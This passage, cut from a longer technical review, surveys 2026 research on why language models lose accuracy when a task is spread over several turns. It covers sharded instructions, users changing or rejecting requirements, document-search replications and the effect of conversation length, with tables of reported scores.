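When a task is split over several messages, models may rely on their earlier wrong attempts. On code, database queries and summaries, answers grew longer with each attempt, and the last attempts tended to be 20% to 300% longer than answers to a single prompt. Even the correct programs were 27% longer than correct programs written from the full prompt, which suggests that models kept parts of old answers that they no longer needed.

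Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested this cause. They took 2,973 finished sharded conversations and replaced every model reply before the last one with the word "Acknowledged". They left the user's messages unchanged and had the model write its final reply again. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores rose by only 0.027 on average. In a smaller sample, they repeated the word until the replacement was as long as the original reply. The gain was almost the same as with the single word (0.068 and 0.069), so the shorter history does not explain the gain.

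They then chose 237 conversations in which the model had done clearly worse than with the full prompt, and replaced one reply at a time. At least one replacement improved the final score in 63.7% of these conversations. This percentage probably overstates the harm from earlier replies, since each selected conversation had about six replacements to try and plenty of room for improvement. Together, the results of Li and colleagues suggest that a bad early reply can ruin a conversation, but that earlier replies are not the main reason for the average loss. Earlier replies may also contain useful work, which the replacement removes along with the mistakes.

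**Models can neglect the middle of a conversation.** In the summary task, every message adds new documents, and the citations show which ones a model used. In summaries written after the eighth message, 20% of the citations pointed to documents from that message, 13% to documents from the first, and only 8% each to documents from the second and third. An even spread would give each message about 12%. The pattern was weaker in the better models, and it was found in a single task where every message adds a lot of text.

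For each model and instruction, the researchers sorted the ten sharded runs by average reply length. On five of the six tasks, the runs with the shortest replies scored 10% to 50% higher than those with the longest. The exception was calling software tools, where runs with very short replies scored worst. This comparison is more convincing than the one about early answers because it holds the model and the instruction constant. Still, the average difference between the shortest and longest replies is only about five points, and models may write long replies because the conversation has already gone wrong.

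### When one extra message is enough

One objection to sharding is that few people reveal a task in such small pieces. To find out how much the number of pieces matters, Laban and colleagues took 31 instructions with eight pieces each and merged the pieces to make versions with two to seven, so that only the number of messages changed. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini attempted each version ten times.

The loss appeared even when the task was split over only two messages. GPT-4o's aptitude fell from 100 with the whole task in one prompt to 87 with two messages, and its unreliability rose from 19 to 49. GPT-4o-mini's aptitude fell from 90 to 68, and its unreliability rose from 32 to 45.

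Laban and colleagues conclude that the number of pieces an instruction is split into makes little difference, and that only giving everything at once improves reliability. Their figures only partly support the first claim. With four or more pieces, unreliability was between 62 and 71 for GPT-4o and between 53 and 59 for GPT-4o-mini, clearly higher than with two. A user who gives most of the details in the first message therefore probably still gains something. The researchers also note that instructions with eight pieces are more complex than the average in their main experiment, where three to five is typical, so splitting a simpler task in two may do less damage.

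Models do some tasks just as well when the task is split over several messages. In a further test, the researchers had the same two models translate 30 German documents into English and revealed two more sentences with each message. GPT-4o-mini scored 41.7 with the whole document and 42.1 in conversation, while GPT-4o's score rose from 35.9 to 40.9. A model can translate each pair of sentences almost independently and add the result to what it already has, whereas in the house-flipping problem the fourth message changes the whole answer.

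From this, Laban and colleagues infer that a task is most at risk when the model has to produce something new, the instruction contains several requirements, and each new requirement affects the entire answer. This hypothesis is based on only seven tasks, but it matches the results so far. It also fits the dispute over self-contained turns, since a benchmark of separate questions would miss most of the loss.

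### A stress test and a possible underestimate

Laban and colleagues call their experiment a "stress test" and say that its results should not be read as a direct measure of how models behave with real users. They also write that the experiment most likely underestimates how unreliable models are in real conversations and how often they get lost. These two statements seem at first to conflict.

The result may be an underestimate because the simulated user makes the task easy. The first message always states the general aim, every later piece of information is correct and relevant, and by the end the model has everything it needs. Real users misunderstand terms, give up in frustration or want something that cannot be done, and they may never provide all the details. Laban and colleagues cite an experiment by Chang and colleagues (2025) in which people had to convey a complete instruction through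 a chat window and revealed all of it only 34% of the time. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) adds that simulated users in general tend to miss the friction that real users bring, which could make tests based on them too optimistic. The lenient scoring rule also helps the models.

But the simulated user is also less helpful than many people in some ways. It rarely objects to anything. A person who asked about Andrew's pastries and received calories for a chocolate croissant would probably have stopped the model there, and the rest of the conversation might have gone well. Real users can also put several details into one message or repeat an important one. These differences would make the results too pessimistic, and the experiment doesn't show whether they outweigh the differences that make the results too optimistic.

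The two statements are compatible if they refer to different quantities. Let $L$ be the average loss in conversations where a user reveals one task in pieces, $L_0$ the loss in all other conversations, and $p$ the share of conversations of the first kind. The average loss in use is then

$$\bar L = p\,L+(1-p)\,L_0.$$

The experiment estimates $L$ under difficult conditions and does not measure $p$. In about 32% of the commercial conversations that Tannenbaum analysed, no single message contained all the content his rules detected. If we take this as a rough value for $p$ and assume no loss in the other conversations, a 39% loss in the affected conversations gives an overall loss of about 13%. Even if $L$ were as high as 50% with real users, the overall loss would still be only 16%.

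So the experiment may well underestimate the loss within this kind of conversation, but 39% may be far too high as an average over everything people do with chat models. The claim about how often models get lost in real use is harder to defend because it depends on $p$.

The choice of tasks also limits the result. All six are in English, use only text, and have answers that a program or a fixed scoring method can check. Laban and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave open whether the same loss occurs in creative writing, in other languages, or with images or speech.

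### Results for newer models

All 15 models in the original experiment date from 2025 or earlier. The awards committee at ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, discussed the models' age as a concern before giving the study one of its two main awards. *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers* (Kamath, Artzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committee still considers the study's conclusions and method relevant to current models.

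Later tests mostly support that judgement. Laban's team repeated the six tasks with models from GPT-5 onwards, and the average loss shrank from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Python programming improved most, with some models losing only 10% to 20%. The conversations in the original experiment were short, with most tasks fitting within 8,000 tokens and the summary task within 20,000, although according to the article's headline the loss comes from chatting for too long.

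*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an average loss of 36 percentage points for eight models on four of the same tasks, although GPT-5.6 Luna lost only 3 points on code. The researchers score only the final reply, which is stricter than counting the best attempt.

Li and colleagues also compared full and sharded prompts, using five models that included GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. In 977 of the 2,989 model-instruction pairs with usable scores, about a third, the model did clearly worse in conversation, meaning that it failed a task it had solved from the full prompt or, on captions and summaries, scored lower by at least a tenth of the scale. The loss varied with both the task and the model. A high score on full prompts did not predict a small loss, but it could still predict a model's rank in conversation, because a strong model can lose more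 than a weaker one and still score higher.

These results date from September 2026 or earlier and do not cover the flagship models released that autumn. They show that the problem outlasted at least one generation of models, and that code was the first area where some models largely overcame it.

### A replication with document search

Many chat products use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a collection of documents before replying and pass the most relevant passages to the model. The user's wording then affects what the search finds as well as how the model interprets the request, so a conversation can cause errors at either step.

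Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation*, adapted the sharding method to such systems. They used 750 questions whose answers require facts from several documents. For example, a question might describe a television series as the work of whoever voices a certain character. GPT-4o-mini split each question into clues, and the researchers reviewed all of them by hand. Unlike the pieces in the original study, these clues have a fixed order, so a later one can refer back to "that person" or "that film".

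Ten models answered the questions with seven search methods and without search. With five runs per question, this came to 1.5 million conversations. The F1 score measures how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one, from 0 for no overlap to 100 for a full match. As in the original study, a conversation's score is that of its best attempt.

When the system searched with all of the user's messages so far, the average score fell from 43.6 with the full question to 38.5 in conversation, a relative loss of 11.7%. When it searched with only the latest message, the loss was 16.3%. Without search, the models relied on what they had learned in training, and their scores fell by 17%, from 23.0 with the full question to 19.0 in conversation.

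These losses are much smaller than 39%, and the type of task is a plausible reason. The answer to such a question is usually a name or a date, so a model that guesses wrongly at first can replace its answer when the next clue arrives, without having to revise a whole program. The two studies also average differently. The 11.7% is the drop in the overall average, whereas the 39% is an average of separate ratios.

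As before, the concatenated condition makes it possible to split the loss:

$$P_{\text{full}}-P_{\text{sharded}}=\underbrace{(P_{\text{full}}-P_{\text{concatenated}})}_{\text{rewording}}+\underbrace{(P_{\text{concatenated}}-P_{\text{sharded}})}_{\text{turn-by-turn delivery}}.$$

The table gives the results for searches that use all of the user's messages. A negative number is a gain.

| Search method | Full score | Loss from rewording | Loss from turn-by-turn delivery | Total loss |
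|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| BM25 | 36.5 | 11.7 | −5.2 | 6.5 |
| HippoRAG2 | 50.6 | 7.1 | −0.3 | 6.8 |
| HippoRAG | 45.6 | 1.4 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| Average of all seven | 43.6 | 5.8 | −0.6 | 5.1 |

With document search, the rewording accounts for the whole average loss, and delivering the clues one at a time slightly improves scores. In the original study, by contrast, the rewording lowered the models' scores by only about 5% from their full scores, and most of the 39% loss came from the turn-by-turn delivery. Comparing only full and sharded scores would not have shown this difference.

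BM25, for example, looks for documents that contain the same words as the query. When the question was reworded as a list of conversational clues, the share of the necessary passages that BM25 found fell from 45.6% to 18.6%. In conversation, the system searched again after every message, and all of its searches together found 35.3%, which recovered part of the loss. HippoRAG, by contrast, first uses a language model to pick out the names in the query, which makes it less sensitive to phrasing. It lost little from the rewording and more when the clues were spread over several messages.

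The small average effect of the turns therefore combines a benefit from repeated searching with a drop in the model's own performance. To isolate that drop, Handa and Azad compared conversations and full questions in which the search had found every necessary passage. The models still scored 11.6 points lower in conversation, often because they failed to put the facts together.

Google's Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7 points in conversation, on average across the seven search methods, while GPT-5.6 Luna, the strongest model in the test, lost 5.4. Llama-3.3-70B scored 5.1 points higher than Gemma when given the full question in a single turn, but the two were about level in conversation.

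Although Gemma's average score held up in conversation, its unreliability nearly doubled. Across all ten models, unreliability rose by 47%, from 13.4 to 19.7 points, while aptitude fell by only 1.9 points. This is a smaller version of the pattern in the original study, and pass-or-fail scoring is less likely to explain it here because F1 also gives credit for partly correct answers. A user who asks only once is therefore more likely to get an unusually bad answer in conversation than from a complete question, even with a model whose average score holds up.

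## Requirements that change during the conversation

The simulated user in the sharding experiments adds details but never takes anything back. Real users also correct themselves, move on to another task, or consider a change and decide against it. In the invented example below, the user has asked for a restaurant with a table for four on Friday.

| What the user does | Message | In effect afterwards | To be disregarded |
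|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a detail | "One of us is vegan." | Restaurant, Friday, four people, vegan food | Nothing |
| Revises a detail | "Make it Saturday." | Restaurant, Saturday, four people | Friday |
| Switches task | "Now write the invitation." | Invitation, Friday, four people | The restaurant search |
| Floats a change and rejects it | "Would Saturday be better? No, keep Friday." | Restaurant, Friday, four people | Saturday |

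When users only add details, everything they said earlier still holds, so a model that remembers all of it has the information it needs. In the other three cases, the history also contains statements the model has to disregard, and nothing in the old messages marks them as out of date. The model may also have to drop its own conclusions. For example, if it recommended a restaurant because the place is quiet on Fridays, that reason no longer applies when the dinner moves to Saturday.

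Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs on Conversational Text-to-SQL under Chain Ambiguity and Intent Drift*, give a formal test for whether a user has withdrawn or replaced a requirement. If $S_{\text{before}}$ is the set of requirements in effect before the change and $S_{\text{after}}$ the set afterwards, the condition is

$$S_{\text{before}} \not\subseteq S_{\text{after}}.$$

A new detail does not meet this condition, because it only adds to the set of requirements. A change that the user suggests and then rejects does not meet it either, because the same requirements apply before and after. But the rejected idea stays in the conversation history, and that alone can cause mistakes.

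### Conversations that end on a benchmark item

When users change their minds, grading is harder because somebody has to establish the right answer to the changed task. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) avoids this problem by building conversations backwards. Each conversation ends on a task taken from an existing benchmark, so the benchmark's own grader can score the last reply.

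One of their items asks for the name of an ancient village. The clues are that it belongs to a National Historic Landmark dating from A.D. 1350, that the landmark has a trail of a certain length, and that it lies about 35 miles from Santa Fe's airport. A language model separates the question from the clues. To create a revision, it replaces a detail with a wrong one, such as A.D. 1400, which the user gives early and later corrects. To create a switch, it invents an earlier question, such as how long the trail is, that shares some of the clues. A program then spreads the additions, revisions and switches over the turns and writes the user's messages. GPT-5.1 checks the material, and the researchers reject an item if details invented for an earlier question would change the final answer.

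The main experiment uses two changes of each kind, which makes seven turns including the opening message. The tasks come from GSM8K, BIRD-SQL (database queries), BrowseComp+ (difficult search questions) and SWE-Bench Verified (repairs to real software, checked by unit tests). The table shows GPT-5.5's accuracy in per cent.

| Changes | GSM8K | BIRD-SQL | BrowseComp+ | SWE-Bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
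| None (one prompt) | 99.0 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| Two details added | 96.0 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| Two details revised | 97.0 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
| Two switches of task | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| All six | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

The six changes together lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy on GSM8K from 99.0% to 80.5%, and the other eight models lost between 16 and 22 percentage points. Losses on the other benchmarks varied much more. On BIRD-SQL, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 3 points and DeepSeek V3.2 lost 23.

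The number of turns does not seem to explain the loss on GSM8K. GPT-5.1 scored 87.0% in four-turn conversations with one change of each kind. It scored 87.5% when the user repeated earlier messages to bring the total to seven turns, but 82.0% when the three extra turns introduced new changes. The repetition may have helped the model use earlier details, which could hide a small effect of length. GPT-5.1's reasoning mode did not help, as the model scored 82.0% with it and 83.0% without it.

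Tack and colleagues conclude that switching task is the hardest kind of change. Their figures support this for maths and database queries, but in the search task GPT-5.5 lost 19 points when the user added details late and 3 when the user switched task. In a separate test on GSM8K conversations, GPT-5.1 had to state what the user currently wanted, and it was right 96% of the time after two revisions and 82% after two switches.

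Some models lost little or nothing on SWE-Bench Verified. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 86% to 84%, a difference of one task out of 50, and DeepSeek V3.2 stayed at 76%. Three other models fell to zero: GPT-5.1 from 72%, Grok 4.20 from 84% and Mistral Large 3 from 56%.

A model could score zero without misunderstanding every user, because it could also run out of tool calls. The standard limit was 100 calls per turn, for example to search files or run a test, and Tack and colleagues found that several models reached it. Fewer than 4 of every 100 calls ran or edited code, and the rest explored files. The researchers had doubled the limit for DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.6, which reached it more easily. DeepSeek, the one model that lost nothing, could therefore make twice as many calls as the three that scored zero.

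### Changes that the user considers and rejects

In Tack and colleagues' study, the simulated users go through with every change. Chen and colleagues, in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, also test changes that the user does not go through with. Their benchmark, Intent-Eval, presents each of 414 code, database, actions and maths tasks from Laban and colleagues in four kinds of conversation.

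In one task, a chef buys four 50-pound bags of onions at $1.50 a pound and spends $300. The user reveals the quantities and the price one at a time, and the conversations differ after the user mentions the four bags.

- In the plain version, the user simply continues with the next fact.
- In the neutral version, the user first asks two questions about the number of bags, such as why it matters for the result.
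- In the rejected version, the user suggests two bags instead of four and then tells the model to ignore the suggestion.
- In the accepted version, the user makes the same suggestion and then confirms it, which changes the right answer to $150.

Chen and colleagues also put the suggestion and the decision at the end of the complete original prompt, which tests their effect without a conversation. In another control, they state the revised task directly in the prompt. The table shows average accuracy across eight models, in per cent.

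| Version | One prompt | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Original task, no change | 91.7 | 55.4 |
| Two neutral questions | not tested | 51.0 |
| Change accepted | 85.1 | 49.9 |
| Change rejected | 84.2 | 47.4 |
| Revised task stated directly | 90.9 | not applicable |

Most of the loss comes from spreading the task over several turns. The revised tasks are only slightly harder than the originals, since the models score 90.9% when given them directly in the prompt.

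A change that is suggested and then rejected leaves the task and the right answer as they were. It still lowers accuracy by 8.1 points in conversation and by 7.5 points when the suggestion and its rejection appear in a single prompt. Much of the harm is therefore unrelated to having multiple turns.

Much of the single-prompt effect comes from the small models. When the rejected change was in a single prompt, the scores of the two smallest models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, fell by an average of 19 points, and those of the other six by only 3.5. In conversation, those six lost 5.9 points, so conversation may make the problem somewhat worse for the stronger models. The comparison is not exact, because models could write up to 4,096 tokens per reply in conversation but only 1,000 in response to a single prompt.

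More than half of the average drop after neutral questions comes from the code scores of three models, so the effect is less general than it appears from the average. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, solved 88% of the code tasks in the plain conversation, 58% after neutral questions and 81% after a rejected change. Confusion about which requirement holds is unlikely to explain the drop, since the questions don't propose anything. The questions may instead have changed the form of the models' final replies, but the published scores are not enough to confirm this.

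Repeated changes of mind lower accuracy more. In a test with four models and 372 of the tasks, four rounds of neutral questions lowered accuracy by 8.1 points compared with the plain conversation. Four different suggestions, each followed by a rejection, lowered it by 20.8 points.

### What the user mentioned and what is in effect

In two of the recorded errors, the model used a number that the user had already rejected or replaced. In one task, Jairus earns $0.80 per job and Jenny earns $0.50, and each completes 20 jobs. The user suggested $0.90 for Jairus and then rejected the idea. GPT-5.6 Luna still used $0.90 and answered that Jairus earns $8 more than Jenny, but the correct answer was $6. In another task, the user raised a car payment from 20% to 21% of a $2,400 pay cheque, but Claude Sonnet 5 still used 20%.

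Chen and colleagues call this pattern "mentioned-as-in-effect" confusion: a model treats something in the conversation as a requirement although the user has rejected or replaced it. They examined errors on tasks that a model solved in the plain conversation but failed after a change. Across ten models, the rejected suggestion appeared in 446 of the 748 errors that followed a rejection (59.6%), and the old requirement appeared in 201 of the 649 errors that followed an accepted change (31.0%).

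These shares probably overstate the confusion. The automatic check counts any mention of a rejected suggestion, even in an explanation or a code comment. A reply that correctly notes the rejection and then fails for another reason would therefore count. Chen and colleagues do not report how often rejected suggestions appear in correct replies, which would give a baseline.

Some of the 748 errors would also have occurred without the rejected change, because results vary between runs. The published scores imply that on about 345 tasks the model failed in the plain conversation but succeeded after a rejected change.

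Mentioning a requirement the user has dropped can also be a fault. *AFVE-Bench* (2026) examines revised texts that adopt the new requirement but still describe the old one. For example, if a user asks for a formal invitation instead of a casual one, the new version should not mention that it is no longer casual. A grader that checks only whether the new requirement is met would miss this fault.

### Why database scores stay near 40% while code improves

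In Intent-Eval's plain conversation, five of the eight models solved 45 or 46 of the 107 database tasks, about 42%. They include GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 as well as the much smaller Gemma-4-26B. With one complete prompt, the same five solved between 93% and 99%. Such similar conversation scores from different models suggest a common obstacle, which could lie in the tasks, the grading or how the models respond.

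Laban and colleagues counted a model's best attempt on these tasks, and GPT-4.1 still scored only about half as well in conversation as it did with all the pieces in one list. Neither missing information nor grading only the final reply explains this gap well.

Training can also raise scores well above 40%. After Chen and colleagues trained Gemma to follow the requirements in effect, its score on plain database conversations rose from 42% to 64%, with the same tasks and grading rule. *Found in Conversation*, by a separate team also cited as Chen and colleagues, reports that training raised Phi-4's score on the sharded database tasks from 38.5% to 82.2%. Phi-4 had already learned from maths problems to wait for missing details. The additional database training used at most 201 examples and taught it only the answer format.

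The models therefore seem likely to share habits that work badly in these conversations, such as answering too early or giving the final answer in an unsuitable form. The results for software tools fit this explanation. Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest of the eight models on complete prompts, scored highest on the actions task in plain conversation, solving 56% compared with 51% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 41% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The grader for this task compares the structure of the model's tool calls with a reference, and *Found in Conversation* reports that it rejects some replies that are correct in substance.

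How the designers divide a request may also matter. Tack and colleagues described the full output of a database query in the opening request, including which columns to return and how to sort them, and kept only the filters for later. GPT-5.5 lost just 4 points on BIRD-SQL when the user added two details this way. In the sharded tasks, by contrast, the opening message gives only the general aim. A model that starts with a broad query and keeps an unnecessary column would normally fail, because the grader compares the query's results with those of a reference query. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the two experiments also used different models and databases.

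Liu and colleagues found similar scores on a different set of database conversations, in which the user withdraws or replaces part of the request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 45.1%, and the much older GPT-4o scored 43.2%. But a model gets credit only if its queries before and after the change are both correct. A model with a 65% chance of getting each query right, independently of the other, would score about 42%, so these results are not evidence of the same difficulty.

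Recent models do much better on code. In Intent-Eval's plain conversation, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 93% of the tasks and DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 95%. The Decoder likewise reported smaller losses on Python in Laban's retest. Chen and colleagues suggest that training for conversational and agentic coding may explain this. The grading may also raise the scores, because a program with some unnecessary code can still pass its tests.

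Intent-Eval provides little evidence of how models handle substantial changes to a program. All its proposed code changes rename a function or method and leave the computation as it was, so a model can satisfy an accepted change by replacing one word. Changing what a program does could require the model to rewrite several connected parts.

*SpecPath* (2026) compares histories that lead to the same final software requirements. It covers five tasks and 14 configurations of coding agents, which are models that edit and run code with tools. Average accuracy was nearly the same whether the agent received the final requirements directly or through a series of revisions. But in 35 of 100 sets of runs where the agent succeeded with the direct version, it failed with at least one of the equivalent histories. Some of these failures may be ordinary variation between runs, since each additional history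 gives the agent another chance to fail.

### When the model receives the correct final requirements

If models fail only because they lose track of which requirements are in effect, telling them should solve the problem. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, tested this with a benchmark called IntentFlux, which turns the six kinds of task that Laban and colleagues used into conversations where the user adds, deletes and replaces requirements. Some deleted requirements are decoys, which the user introduces only to withdraw later. The researchers kept a decoy only if following it would change the grader's verdict.

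All eight models tested solved far fewer tasks in these conversations than from a single prompt. Of the 125 test tasks, 83 have answers that are either right or wrong. Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 79 of these from a single prompt and 33 in the hardest conversations.

To check whether length was responsible, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-122B all the final requirements in the first message and then added neutral confirmations until the conversation was as long as one with changes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model averaged 0.778 with a single prompt, 0.734 in the long conversation without changes and 0.469 with changes. On database queries, it solved 20 of 21 tasks with or without the extra turns, but only 12 when the requirements changed.

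Maths was an exception. The model solved 20 of 21 problems from a single prompt and 14 in the long conversation, whether or not the requirements changed. The extra turns alone apparently caused errors, though the estimate is rough with so few problems.

In a further test, Qwen3.5-122B received the correct final requirements just before it wrote its last reply, with the earlier conversation left in place. In conversations of medium difficulty, this raised its average score from 0.367 to 0.549, closing a little less than half of the gap to the 0.778 it reached with a single prompt.

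Tack and colleagues found a smaller gap of the same kind. On BIRD-SQL, GPT-5.5 scored 80% from a single prompt and 65% after two task switches. It scored 75% when every user message after the first restated the current request.

One likely reason for the remaining loss is that the old values and the model's earlier answers are still in its input. A summary of the current requirements does not remove a wrong query or a calculation based on an outdated number. Zhang and colleagues also saw errors that did not come from following old requirements. In tool-use tasks, models often picked up the new value but put it in the wrong field, and they often correctly left out deleted items.

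Restating the requirements helped more in a live test with tools for tasks such as deliveries and travel bookings. Zhang and colleagues again tested Qwen3.5-122B, scoring partial success on 100 tasks. The model averaged 0.697 when the requirements stayed the same and 0.594 when they changed. When they changed and the user restated the final requirements at the end of the conversation, it averaged 0.720. The model fully completed 19% of the tasks in all three cases.

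## The length of the conversation

In the test by Zhang and colleagues, neutral confirmations alone apparently made Qwen3.5-122B worse at maths. The sharding experiments cannot show whether the length of a conversation alone lowers the quality of replies, because in them more messages also mean more scattered information. A cleaner test compares the reply to a complete request at the end of a conversation with the reply to the same request on its own.

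A conversation can be long because it has many turns, many tokens, or a lot of earlier text that is irrelevant to the latest request, and these vary separately. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assembled test histories of about 100,000 tokens each. Those made from WildChat chats contained 257 user messages on average, while those from an automated research tool contained one. A long contract pasted into one message may all be relevant to the user's question about it, while ten short exchanges about dinner are irrelevant to a question about tax.

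### Complete requests late in a conversation

In TurnWiseEval, Graf and colleagues place up to seven related exchanges before an AlpacaEval instruction, which adds turns but few tokens. In one conversation, the user asks about memorable game-winning plays in sport, then asks for a commentator's description of the last seconds of a championship game. A model can write the description without the first question. The researchers kept the conversations short, at most about 4,700 tokens, to avoid also measuring problems with long inputs.

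The evaluation compares the final reply with two others. For the absolute score, GPT-4.1 judges whether the final reply is better than an older GPT-4 model's reply to the instruction alone. AlpacaEval uses the same GPT-4 reply for comparison, so any difference between the absolute score and the AlpacaEval score comes from the earlier exchanges. The self-comparison uses the tested model's own reply to the instruction alone, and a win rate of 50% means the conversation made no difference.

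The table shows win rates in per cent. The last column is a prediction, explained below.

| Model | Against GPT-4, instruction alone | Against GPT-4, in conversation | Against its own single-turn reply | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat | 88.5 | 83.5 | 40.2 | 39.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.5 | 82.1 | 47.6 | 47.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.4 | 82.5 | 42.0 | 48.4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 69.6 | 67.7 | 48.5 | 47.8 |
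| Olmo 3.1 32B | 60.1 | 52.4 | 34.0 | 42.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.7 | 26.3 | 36.5 | 48.2 |

GPT-4.1 loses only 0.9 points on the absolute score and GPT-5 Chat loses 5.0, yet both models' multi-turn replies win only about 40% of comparisons with their own single-turn replies. Much of this contrast arises because the absolute score compares replies with those of the old GPT-4. A strong model usually beats GPT-4 by a wide margin, so a slightly worse reply still wins, but the same decline often decides a comparison between replies that would otherwise be equally good.

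A simple rating model, similar to those used in chess, makes this precise. Suppose every reply has a strength, and its chance of winning is its share of the two strengths combined. If $w$ is a win rate against GPT-4, the strength relative to GPT-4 is $o=w/(1-w)$. The predicted win rate in the self-comparison is then

$$\frac{o_{\text{conversation}}}{o_{\text{conversation}}+o_{\text{alone}}}.$$

For GPT-5 Chat this gives $5.06/(5.06+7.70)$, or 39.7%, almost exactly the measured 40.2%. Its two results therefore describe a decline of the same size.

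The prediction also works for GPT-5.2 and Qwen, but GPT-4.1, Olmo and Llama do clearly worse against themselves than it implies. One possible reason is that the absolute score corrects for the judge's preference for longer replies and the self-comparison doesn't. The earlier replies in each conversation come from the old GPT-4, and a model that imitates their length may write less than it otherwise would. Each result comes from a single run, so a difference of 0.9 points means little.

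The win rate of Olmo 3 7B, a small open model, falls as conversations get longer. Training on multi-turn data makes this decline less steep. When the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the earlier replies, the absolute scores of six versions of Olmo 3 7B changed by less than two points.

### Up to 21 turns before a yes-or-no question

*Is Length Really A Liability?* (Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni, 2026) tested longer conversations, with four kinds of earlier turns that differed in what they were about. It used 999 questions from BoolQ, a benchmark of factual yes-or-no questions, and also allowed the answer "I don't know". The question came either alone or as the last of 6, 11, 16 or 21 turns.

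- Procedural messages asked the model to confirm, for example, that it would read the question carefully.
- Related messages asked about topics close to the question, such as biofuels before a question on ethanol.
- Ambiguous messages asked similar things about made-up terms.
- Misleading messages also used made-up terms but pushed towards the wrong answer. If the correct answer was yes, the user asked the model to be critical and harsh, and to promise not to say "Yes" just to please.

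In eight of the twelve combinations of three models and four kinds of talk, the balance of correct to incorrect answers improved significantly as the conversation grew. It did not change significantly in three, and it got worse only for Qwen2.5-7B after misleading talk.

Qwen also abstained less often in that condition. Given the question alone, it answered correctly 72% of the time, answered wrongly 19% and said "I don't know" 10%. The published regression coefficients imply roughly 71% right, 25% wrong and 3% "I don't know" after 20 turns of misleading talk. The share of correct answers hardly changed, and mostly wrong answers replaced "I don't know". This is arguably worse for users than it sounds, because they have no reason to check a confident wrong answer.

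Some of the improvements are less impressive than they look. DeepSeek-7B answered only 14% of the questions correctly when they came alone, well below chance, and procedural talk may only have helped it use the required format. Procedural messages also contain instructions, including one not to guess, so they add more than length. All three models are small, and the DeepSeek model dates from 2024. Neergaard and colleagues could not afford to test commercial models. Their results show that length does not have to hurt performance, but they do not show how a current flagship model would behave after 21 turns.

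### What the earlier text contributes

Real conversations contain both useful and useless history. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) removed parts of the history from conversations in WildChat and ShareLM, two collections of real chats, and had four models reply again. GPT-5 then compared the new replies with those based on the full history.

Replacing each earlier model reply with a one-sentence summary often gave equal or better results, with about an eighth of the text. Keeping only the last exchange often worked too, but removing the whole history made results substantially worse. The researchers classified 36.4% of later user messages as making sense on their own, and many others as needing only the exchange just before them.

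The full history sometimes made replies worse because models reused parts of it that no longer applied. In one conversation, a user asked for code that grouped data with UMAP and later asked for t-SNE instead. When the model could see its earlier reply, it introduced a bug by carrying over a distance measure from the UMAP code. It wrote correct code without that reply.

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) measured how seeing their own replies affected models' accuracy on 48 sharded maths problems. GPT-4o-mini solved 90% when it saw only the user's messages and 69% when it also saw its own replies. Mistral-7B fell from 35% to 6%, often because it kept asking for more information after the user had supplied everything. Llama-4 Scout fell from 96% to 85%, which could be chance. Li and colleagues found a smaller average effect across several tasks and newer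 models, and it hardly depended on the length of the history.

### Whether errors compound

A common argument says that long conversations must fail because small risks add up. Suppose that every turn carries a 5% chance of an error from which the model never recovers. The chance of reaching turn $t$ without one is

$$S(t)=0.95^{t},$$

which is about 60% after ten turns and 36% after twenty.

This rate of decline does not match the results for requests that are complete in themselves. At this rate, seven extra turns would cut GPT-4.1's win rate on TurnWiseEval from 83% to 58%, but the measured average for conversations of up to eight turns is 82.5%. Twenty extra turns would cut Qwen2.5's accuracy on BoolQ from 72% to 26%, far below what the regression implies. In the maths tests by Tack and colleagues, three turns of repetition would have cut GPT-5.1's score from 87% to 75% at this rate,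 but the score did not fall.

The formula assumes that every error affects the final answer and that none is ever put right. If the model recovers from an error with probability $r$ at each later turn, and makes a new one with probability $p$, the chance of being on track after $t$ turns is

$$S(t)=\frac{r}{p+r}+\frac{p}{p+r}(1-p-r)^{t}.$$

If a model has a 5% chance of going wrong at each turn ($p=5\%$) and a 20% chance of recovering at each turn after that ($r=20\%$), the chance that it is on track is 81% after ten turns and never falls below 80%. When the last request does not depend on the earlier ones, old errors have almost no influence on the answer, so accuracy barely changes with the length of the conversation.

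Errors persist when each answer builds on the one before. In a second experiment, Şenol gave GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B 100-turn conversations in which they had to track a budget, a stock of goods, laboratory samples or project milestones. One message might report that warehouse B received 40 crates, and the next might ask how many it now holds. A program calculated the exact answer at every turn, and the questions did not get harder. Accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within twenty turns, a relative loss of roughly 9% per turn, which is almost twice the rate in the example.

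When the program replaced the conversation history with a short, correct statement of the current figures, accuracy was 52 to 59 percentage points higher. So the models could still do the calculation late in the conversation if they received the right numbers. The replacement shortened the input, removed the model's mistakes and supplied the solution so far, and the experiment doesn't show how much each change helped. It also used small or older models. Users would have had trouble noticing the decline, because the replies' logical coherence fell far less than their accuracy.

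### Conversations of 12 to 76 turns

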